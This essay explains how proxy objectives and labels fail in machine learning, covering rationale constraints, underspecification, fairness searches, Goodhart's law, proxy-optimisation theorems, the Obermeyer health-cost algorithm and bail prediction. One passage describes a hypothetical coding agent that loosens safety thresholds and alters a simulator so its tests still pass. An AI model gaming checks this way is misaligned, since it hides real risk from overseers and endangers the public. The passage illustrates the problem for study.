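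They used FEVER, where a model checks claims against Wikipedia passages, and MultiRC, a test of reading comprehension:

| Training | FEVER, before and after | Drop | MultiRC, before and after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without human rationales | 87.8% to 82.6% | 5.2 | 65.4% to 63.6% | 1.8 |
| With human rationales | 90.2% to 81.4% | 8.8 | 68.7% to 63.7% | 5.0 |

The drops were larger with human rationales partly because the scores started higher. On MultiRC, rationales helped on ordinary text, but the two models performed almost equally well once the misleading sentence was added.

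On MultiRC, the selections of the model trained on rationales agreed much better with the human markings, but that model also selected the misleading sentence 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the other model. It may have learned to select sentences that resemble the question, which would include both the evidence and the misleading sentence.

Changing the training texts helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two unrelated Wikipedia sentences into each text and penalised the model for selecting them. For the model trained on human rationales, the drop on FEVER shrank from 8.8 to 3.9 points, but the drop on MultiRC shrank only from 5.0 to 4.6.

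Some of the difficulty lies in the rationales themselves. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found that human rationales on MultiRC were no more useful than the full text once about 40% of their words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Ordinary training reached 68.1% accuracy, plain training on rationales 67.0%, and the best of 72 variants 71.2%. That variant selected whole sentences, treated missed words as worse than extra ones, and let the model see the unselected text as well. The drawback of showing the unselected text is that the model no longer has to base its answer on the selected words.

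Some of the evidence from text is encouraging. Across two classification tasks and six datasets, *ER-Test* (2022) found that training on rationales had little effect on familiar data but brought large gains on unfamiliar data. The best way to match a model to the rationales differed between tasks.

### Where constraints have worked

Ying and colleagues designed *VisFIS* partly to answer the experiment with random marks, and they used the same control. They tested it on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the exact locations of the relevant objects are known. When the usual answers changed between training and testing, accuracy was 36.8% with ordinary training, 43.8% with the four objectives and correct marks, and 33.3% with the same objectives and random marks, so this time the content of the marks mattered. The gains were smaller on photographs, about 2 to 3 points.

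Alignment alone added 4.8 points on the computer-generated scenes, so constraining attributions can have a stronger effect than it did in the 2026 benchmark. Ying and colleagues also examined about 4 million individual predictions. Among explanations with high fidelity, the model was right about 90% of the time when agreement with the human marks was greatest and about 12.5% when it was least. Among explanations with low fidelity, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that agreement is informative only when the explanation describes the model correctly.

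A constraint is more likely to work when the rationale comes from knowledge of what causes the outcome. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to locate crack tips in aluminium from measurements of how the surface moved. A formula from fracture mechanics gives the stress around a crack tip, so they could calculate which region should matter. As controls, they trained some networks to attend to the corners of the image and others with no target, with ten networks in each group.

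On new data from an experiment with different specimens and loads, the networks marked a single connected patch, as they should, in 94% of cases with a simple map of the high-stress region, 86% without a target, and 78% and 85% with the two misleading targets. Fidelity improved with the physical target and got worse with the misleading ones. But a graded version of the same stress map gave only 67%, with large differences between networks, so correct physics wasn't enough. A single patch can also be in the wrong place, and the new data had no labels to check this.

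Constraints can also work well when developers know exactly where the shortcut is. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) found that accuracy on Decoy MNIST, measured in the group of images on which a model does worst, was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the original gradient penalty and 94.7% with their own penalty. Their version penalizes the gradient across a range of changes to the irrelevant pixels, because a gradient that is small for one image may be large for a slightly different one.

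On photographs of skin lesions, the corresponding figures were 51.7%, 63.0% and 78.2%. An overall average can hide such a gain, which may be why earlier tests on skin photographs found little benefit. The original penalty also lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, while the best new version raised it to 87.3%.

These results are much better than those for the corner squares in the 2026 benchmark, possibly because the tasks differ in several ways. Decoy MNIST has digits on a plain background, and its masks mark only the square. The benchmark has objects in random positions on cluttered photographs, and its constraint applied to everything outside the object.

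The third favourable case involves changing the training data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image descriptions given to question-answering models often lack the information a question asks about. A penalty can't teach a model to use an object its input doesn't contain. When they corrected the descriptions, methods based on relevant image regions became much more effective.

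Models could also pass the usual tests for the wrong reasons. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), one network answered 44.6% of questions correctly on a test with changed answer frequencies, but two thirds of those correct answers didn't depend on the relevant part of the image. The paper therefore introduces a test that replaces the relevant object in the image description, such as a cat with a dog, and changes the correct answer to match. The same network scored 16.3% on this test. It scored 64.4% after being trained, without penalizing its explanations, on inputs that always described the relevant objects correctly.

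### Tests that would show success

The most direct test is to change only the shortcut and measure how the prediction changes. For the X-ray model, staff could put the sticker from a severe case on the film of a mild one. With the weights of 0.83 and 0.08 from the earlier example, making the sticker brighter by 1 raises the predicted severity by 0.08, which is the model's remaining reliance on it. Changing only the lung shows whether the model has learned to use the right evidence, which changing the sticker can't show.

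Developers should also repeat the training with random rationales and tune that run just as carefully. If accuracy improves as much as before, the content of the real rationales didn't cause the gain. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, because a model that really uses the image should be able to do well on the test without a large drop there. A drop isn't conclusive, however, because a model that stops using a shortcut that matches 95% of the training labels may well lose training accuracy.

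An explanation can look acceptable without any change in the model, so its agreement with the constraint is weak evidence unless there is also evidence about the model's behaviour. Agreement is more convincing when it also improves under an attribution method not used in training, and when fidelity doesn't fall.

Checks on familiar data can't replace a test in which the shortcut fails. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how well about 100 models would perform once the usual answers changed. Accuracy on familiar data correlated with that performance at 0.863. Adding measures of how the models responded to relevant and irrelevant regions didn't improve the prediction, with a correlation of 0.852.

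The developer needs to choose the penalty weight on data separate from the final test data. The developer also has to decide beforehand which measure matters most, because in the 2026 benchmark, choosing the weight for agreement or fidelity instead of accuracy could change which objective looked best.

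## What happens to a goal the objective does not mention

A penalty or constraint gives the learner a measure of a goal, even if a poor one. Without any measure, an omitted goal can suffer in two ways. Many models may score equally well on the objective and differ only in how well they meet the omitted goal, so chance or a built-in preference of the learner determines which model training produces. The omitted goal may also conflict with the stated one, in which case the learner can improve its score by sacrificing the omitted goal.

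In the X-ray example, the lung and the sticker fit the training data equally well, so the objective did not favor either one. Competition between the objective and a goal it omits is more dangerous than this kind of tie, because a more powerful learner makes the competition worse.

### Models that tie

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that predict about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They tested for this by training a network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training.

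In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on altered ones:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
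| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average got about 22% right, and a copy one standard deviation below it got about 17%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do better. A larger network, with 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, showed the same tiny spread there but a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast.

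In another test, closer to fairness, they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured the correlation between each version's choices and the share of women in each profession in American employment figures. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A developer would therefore have needed to measure the stereotypes to pick a version with much weaker ones, but could have done so while losing at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

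The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records improved the predictions, so any accurate model would tend to learn it, whatever the seed. Retraining with several seeds can help distinguish this problem from a tie between equally accurate models. If every copy has the same fault, the data or the objective probably favours it. If only some copies have it, a model without the fault may be almost as accurate.

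### Searching for a fairer model

Researchers call the models within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best one a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat L(h) \le \hat L(h^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

The whole set is usually impossible to list, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, so researchers either sample from it or search it for a model with a particular property.

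In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) ask how much fairness can be gained by searching for it. They begin with an ideal model that approves everyone whose true probability of, say, repaying a loan is above 50%. They then consider every other set of approvals and rejections for the same people that is nearly as accurate.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups and will accept a one-point loss of accuracy, or two extra mistakes among the 200. The ideal model refuses 20 people in group B who each have a 45% chance of repaying. Approving one of them raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%, which adds 0.1 expected mistakes. Approving all 20 therefore adds two expected mistakes and raises the group's approval rate by 20 points.

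A model drawn at random from the set is unlikely to do this. It will turn some borderline approvals into refusals and some refusals into approvals in both groups, so much of the effect on the gap will cancel out. Dai and colleagues support this with theory and with experiments on three datasets. A random choice among nearly equally accurate models gave a much less fair model than a deliberate search.

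This gain sometimes comes with a loss of accuracy. Dai and colleagues prove that in large datasets the average model in the set loses about as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, so a company that allows a loss of one point should expect to lose about one point. Changing one of an ideal model's decisions leaves expected accuracy the same only if the person's chance of repaying is exactly 50%. But no real lender has an ideal model, so a search may well find a model that is fairer than the lender's current one and no less accurate.

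The sets that Dai and colleagues study include models that ordinary training might never produce, so their results show the most a search could achieve. They have fast methods for finding the fairest model under certain conditions, but earlier work they cite proves that the problem is computationally hard in general. According to the same earlier work, a model that looks fairer in the search may not stay fairer on new people.

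If one model rejects a loan application that an equally accurate model would approve, the applicant may have grounds to doubt that the rejection was objective, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. Models disagree more often than their similar accuracy figures suggest. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs, on average. For loans, the chance of a different answer depends partly on how uncertain the prediction is. If a lender's predictions are less certain for women than for men, its decisions about women will be more arbitrary, even if the approval rates are equal.

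### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

Dai and colleagues describe how US courts test a claim of disparate impact. The plaintiff first shows that a company gives loans, jobs or housing to different groups at different rates. The company can reply that the practice is a business necessity, often by arguing that its model is as accurate as possible and that reducing the disparity would make it less accurate. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the business as well with a smaller disparity, such as a fairer model with the same accuracy.

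Because many models are equally accurate, the company cannot explain its choice by accuracy alone, which weakens its defence. Black and other scholars have therefore proposed requiring companies to search for alternatives before they use a model, instead of waiting for a plaintiff to find one. Some companies, mostly financial institutions, already do this.

Federal pressure to do so has weakened. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

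At least two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed one of them in federal court on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes that suit for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. Companies may still face private claims where a statute allows them, because a law stays in force when an agency stops enforcing it. But a lender that never looks for a fairer model now faces less risk of action by federal regulators.

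### When the omitted goal competes with the stated one

Searching among models that score equally well on the objective works because the objective doesn't favour the model that is worse on the omitted goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harder case, in which the objective favours the worse model.

They describe the state of the world by a list of attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each of which people would like to be higher. $U(s)$ is the true value of a state. Limited resources mean that not every state is possible:

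$$C(s) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The cost $C$ rises with every attribute, and attribute $i$ can't fall below $b_i$. An AI system changes the state step by step to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, and the system eventually raises it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then be higher, so the system would not yet have reached the best state.

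Their example is a content recommendation platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure.

To put numbers on this, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the platform starts at (4, 4, 6, 5.66). If the system raises the first two attributes together and shrinks the others in proportion, the values change as follows:

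| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Proxy | Diversity plus well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.00 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6 | 12.00 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 14.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |

At first the change helps a little, because revenue and engagement quality were slightly low. After that, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the last 0.14-point gain takes away 2 points of diversity and well-being.

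Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, the true value gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{2 s_i}$$

The right-hand side applies to this example. At the start, a unit of resources adds 1/8 of a point if the platform puts it into revenue but only 1/12 if it puts it into diversity, so moving resources to revenue helps. Once all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and any further move does harm.

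### How far the loss can go

On the platform, true value stops falling at 14.14 because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. The second theorem concerns losses of value with no such limit. It assumes that, if these floors are ignored, the set of states that meet the resource limit and are worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded) for every level $u$. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either exceeds the resource limit or lowers the value below $u$.

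Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually reduce true value to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, provided the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. By the same theorem, if the condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proof extends the argument for the first theorem. Among the states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state, the system can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, as long as the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least $u$. A system that keeps approaching the highest possible proxy value must therefore end up in states worth less than $u$.

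Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example that shows how much true value can depend on the floor. True value is $x + y$, the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. With a floor of zero for $y$, the system ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of 4.25. With a floor of −10, $y$ would fall by 10 while $x$ rose only to 4.32, and true value would drop to −5.68.

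### When omission does no harm

Both theorems require that lowering the omitted attribute frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy, so they don't show that every omission causes harm. If community well-being drew on no shared resources, reducing it would not help raise the proxy, and whether it fell would depend on chance, as with the tied models. If users left the platform whenever well-being fell, lowering it would reduce revenue, so a system that maximized revenue would have to protect it. The theorems exclude this second case by assuming that an attribute can always fall while the others stay the same.

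Fairness goals differ in the same way: demographic parity competes with accuracy when the groups' repayment rates differ, while equalised odds need not.

Complete optimisation is another strong assumption. Real training often stops well short of the best score, either by design or because the search is imperfect. A platform that stopped when all four attributes reached 5 would have the highest true value possible. The theorems describe only where the process ends, and Neth points out that they can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

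Whether optimisation lowers true value also depends on the starting point. If the platform began at (3, 3, 3, 3), it would be using only 36 of its 100 units of resources and have a true value of 12. Optimising the same incomplete proxy would still destroy diversity and well-being, but true value would rise to 14.14. Neth makes this objection to the second theorem, which shows that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough but doesn't show that they are.

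Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes too much. The condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, because even the most extreme states are then worth at least that minimum. But a system could still make things much worse without making them infinitely bad.

Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, the first theorem implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. On the platform, a state with no community well-being can have a true value of at most 17.32. The first starting point meets the condition because its true value is 19.66, but the second, at 12, doesn't.

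A more useful test than compactness is to ask whether people would accept losing this attribute completely in return for the best possible result on everything else, because they can judge that trade. They would obviously not give up patient safety at a well-run hospital, but they might give up a minor convenience at a badly run service.

A designer can also forbid a system from raising its proxy objective by sacrificing attributes that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system must leave those attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, then every rise in the proxy is an equal rise in true value. They admit that it is hard to make a system protect many attributes that nobody has listed. They also consider revising the proxy as conditions change.

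### Goodhart's law

The platform's decline is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish. Research may improve at first, but eventually people flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

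Whether a measure fails in this way depends on how its errors are distributed. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the discrepancy between a proxy $M$ and the real goal $G$ as

$$\xi = M - G$$

and ask what happens among the models with the very highest proxy scores. Suppose a developer picks the best of 1,000 models by a score that is usually within 2 points of the true quality. If true quality varies by 20 points, the winner will almost certainly be a good model. But if one model in the 1,000 gets 50 extra points through a flaw in the measure, that model will win even if it is mediocre. With only ten candidates, the flawed one would probably not have been among them, so choosing from more models can make the result worse.

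Maier and colleagues describe three regimes, based on mathematical work by others. In the benign regime, extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the goal, and a higher proxy score still means a better model. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the top-scoring models, so further optimisation is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

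The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the AI's objective omits so many things and the discrepancy can grow through any of them. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. But they also say that nobody can determine the regime in advance, since that would require a formula for the real goal. Without that formula, it is also hard to show that the strong regime is the usual one, so their case for a limit is better as an argument for caution than as a prediction.

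### When the list is complete but the weights are wrong

Adding every missing goal to the objective would avoid the failure described in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, but the objective could still make the wrong trade-offs between goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies with this flaw that include every attribute and rise with each of them.

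Giving a goal a very small weight is almost the same as omitting it. If the platform's designers include all four attributes but give revenue twice the weight of each of the others, the system ends at a true value of 18.90, slightly below the original 19.66. If they give revenue ten times the weight, it ends at 12.81, which is worse than the 14.14 that came from omitting two attributes.

Cross and colleagues prove how low true value can fall when the possible states are bounded. Their result depends on the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. For any level $\eta$ below the best possible value, a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly and drives true value to $\eta$ or lower exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less. On the platform, the worst frontier states have one attribute at 10 and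 the rest at zero, for a true value of 10. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. With the wrong trade-off, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

They also show that a proxy can be right about almost everything and still lead to the worst outcome. In their railway example, a system controls two switches, which gives four settings. Its values match people's for three of them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With 20 switches, a system could be wrong about only one of about a million settings and still choose the crash. A test on randomly chosen settings would almost certainly miss the error.

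These theorems prove that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that estimating how likely this is would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to favour.

### How much an objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that judge a system only by the outcomes it brings about. They ask how much information about people's preferences such an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable system pursues it.

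In one example, an energy company tells a coding agent to reduce the number of power cuts and to keep the software passing its simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both numbers look excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has risen. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code.

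Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. One is the value people get if the system acts without any knowledge of the world or of their preferences, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other, much lower, is the value they get if a capable system pursues an unrelated objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $v$ set between the two. To keep average performance at $v$ or above, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

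$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\, v \log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w} \,\right]$$

Here $w$ is the value from the unrelated objective, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. The number $a$ is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the system might face, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. A small $a$ makes the requirement larger because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

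With $v = 0.5$, $w = 0.001$ and $a$ equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a safe objective is out of reach.

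The main version of the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but in practice someone who objects to one blackout objects to nearly all of them. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

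Their last theorem gives a more encouraging result. It adds a penalty that keeps the system's behaviour close to that of a system without any knowledge, and a setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the system may pursue the proxy. If some uninformed ways of acting are better than others, even a proxy with very little information can improve on them at some value of $\lambda$. The platform also had a useful level of optimisation, when its proxy had risen from 8 to 10. The theorem proves that such a level exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

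## When the training target only stands in for the goal

The theorems on omitted attributes assume that somebody has already chosen a proxy. In most prediction projects, a developer makes that choice early, by picking the label. The model is then trained to predict the label as if it were the truth. If the label only stands in for the goal, this choice can leave the goal out of training before anyone considers a penalty or a constraint.

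### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. Outsiders can rarely see how such a product works, but the researchers had its inputs, label and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health.

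The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

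Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure.

The algorithm did its own task well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a score meant roughly the same cost in both groups. With $R$ for the score, $C$ for cost and $H$ for the number of illnesses:

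$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

A model can predict cost accurately and still give a Black patient the same score as a healthier White patient, because care for Black patients costs about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If each extra illness added $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, a Black patient would need 0.9 more illnesses than a White patient to reach the same cost, and therefore the same score. A more accurate cost model would still score these two patients the same.

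Obermeyer and colleagues can't say exactly why spending was lower. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to travel to a doctor or take time off work. Earlier research also found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently.

The usual fairness criteria could easily have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so demographic parity would have given them fewer places. Equalised odds compares predictions with the label, so it can miss errors in the label itself. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in each group need the programme, and this need leads to high costs for 18 of those White patients but only 12 of those Black patients. A model that selects exactly the high-cost patients has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups,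 so it satisfies equalised odds. Yet it selects 90% of the White patients who need the programme and only 60% of the Black patients who need it.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't show what a better label would achieve. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, data no model would have in advance, and it did not add sick White patients from below the cut-off.

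A second experiment tested the label directly. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two thirds of the data, with the same inputs but different labels, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The first three columns of figures show how much of each total came from the 3% of patients whom the model scored highest:

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients among the top 3% |
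|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for a smaller part of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which the programme is supposed to prevent. So even a health system that cares mainly about money might lose little by predicting illness.

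Doctors did not correct for the label when they enrolled patients. Of those they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This reduction comes from stored records, so it doesn't measure how many patients got help as a result. The researchers, working unpaid, planned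 with the maker to build a better predictor of health into a later version.

The repair needed only a label closer to the goal, not a fairness constraint. But a count of illnesses is still a proxy. Someone who can't get to a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and would look healthy by that measure as well as having low medical costs.

### What else a judge may value

A label can also be exactly right for one part of a decision but leave out the rest. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. The error is to conclude that a model would make better decisions than a person because it predicts one outcome better, even though the person was also pursuing other aims.

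Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions, in which an American judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

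Judges released 73.6% of defendants. If they had released the same share in order of the model's predicted risk, lowest first, missed court dates would have fallen by an estimated 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed about 42% fewer people with the same number of missed court dates.

These estimates require guessing whether the people whom judges jailed would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. But judges may have jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, so the researchers also tested a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The reduction in missed court dates was still 58% of the original estimate.

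Judges may care about more than missed court dates. A judge might accept a few more absences to prevent one violent crime, and nobody knows how a given judge weighs the two. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the need for weights by checking each outcome separately, since a rule that does better on every outcome is better however someone weighs them. Their model, trained only on missed court dates, would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, re-arrests for violent crimes by 15%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%.

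This worked because defendants who were likely to miss court also tended to be likely to commit new crimes. Of the 1% of released defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing court, police re-arrested 62.7% for a new crime. The choice of label still made a large difference. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would have cut those crimes by 57.3% instead of 13.3%, and would still have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

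A label can correlate with the goal and still be unsafe to train on. Medical costs also correlate with illness, but the hospital algorithm failed because the gap between them depended on race. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked race separately. Ethnic or racial minorities made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges and would have made up 90.1% under the model. They then ranked Black, Hispanic and White defendants separately and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the number the judges had jailed from each group. This preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Stricter limits lowered the minority share of the jail population below the judges' figure and still resulted in fewer missed court dates than under the judges.

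Some judges may also want to spare a defendant's job or family, but the records had no information on either. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more closely. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest of the tests, because judges might follow official guidelines out of deference, even at the expense of an aim they care about.

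Later research supports the finding that judges make prediction errors, but not necessarily the large gains. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A separate analysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported by Courthouse News, estimated that at least 20% of the New York judges it covered made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. In practice, however, judges often override prediction tools, and a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*, found that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

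Bail is also an unusually favourable case, and Kleinberg and colleagues chose it for that reason. The law limits the judge to a prediction, so there are few legitimate aims to omit. In sentencing, a judge may also have to deter other people, punish the offender in proportion to the crime, and take account of remorse. A model that predicts reoffending better than a judge therefore wouldn't necessarily improve sentences.

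### Choosing among several targets

Often no single label is clearly right. A company that wants to hire good salespeople could predict their annual sales, how well they work with colleagues or whether customers like them. Even a lender has to decide how many missed payments count as a default. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines how much such choices affect who is selected when places are limited.

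They train one model per target, put the predictions on a common scale, and combine them into an index:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\hat y^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = 1$$

Here $\hat y^{(k)}$ is the prediction for target $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Giving one target a weight of 1 is the same as using that target alone. Some public agencies already combine predictions this way. For example, a tool that allocates housing help in Allegheny County adds the predicted chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits.

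An index can select people whom none of its targets would select alone. Take three invented patients and a programme with one place:

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.35 |

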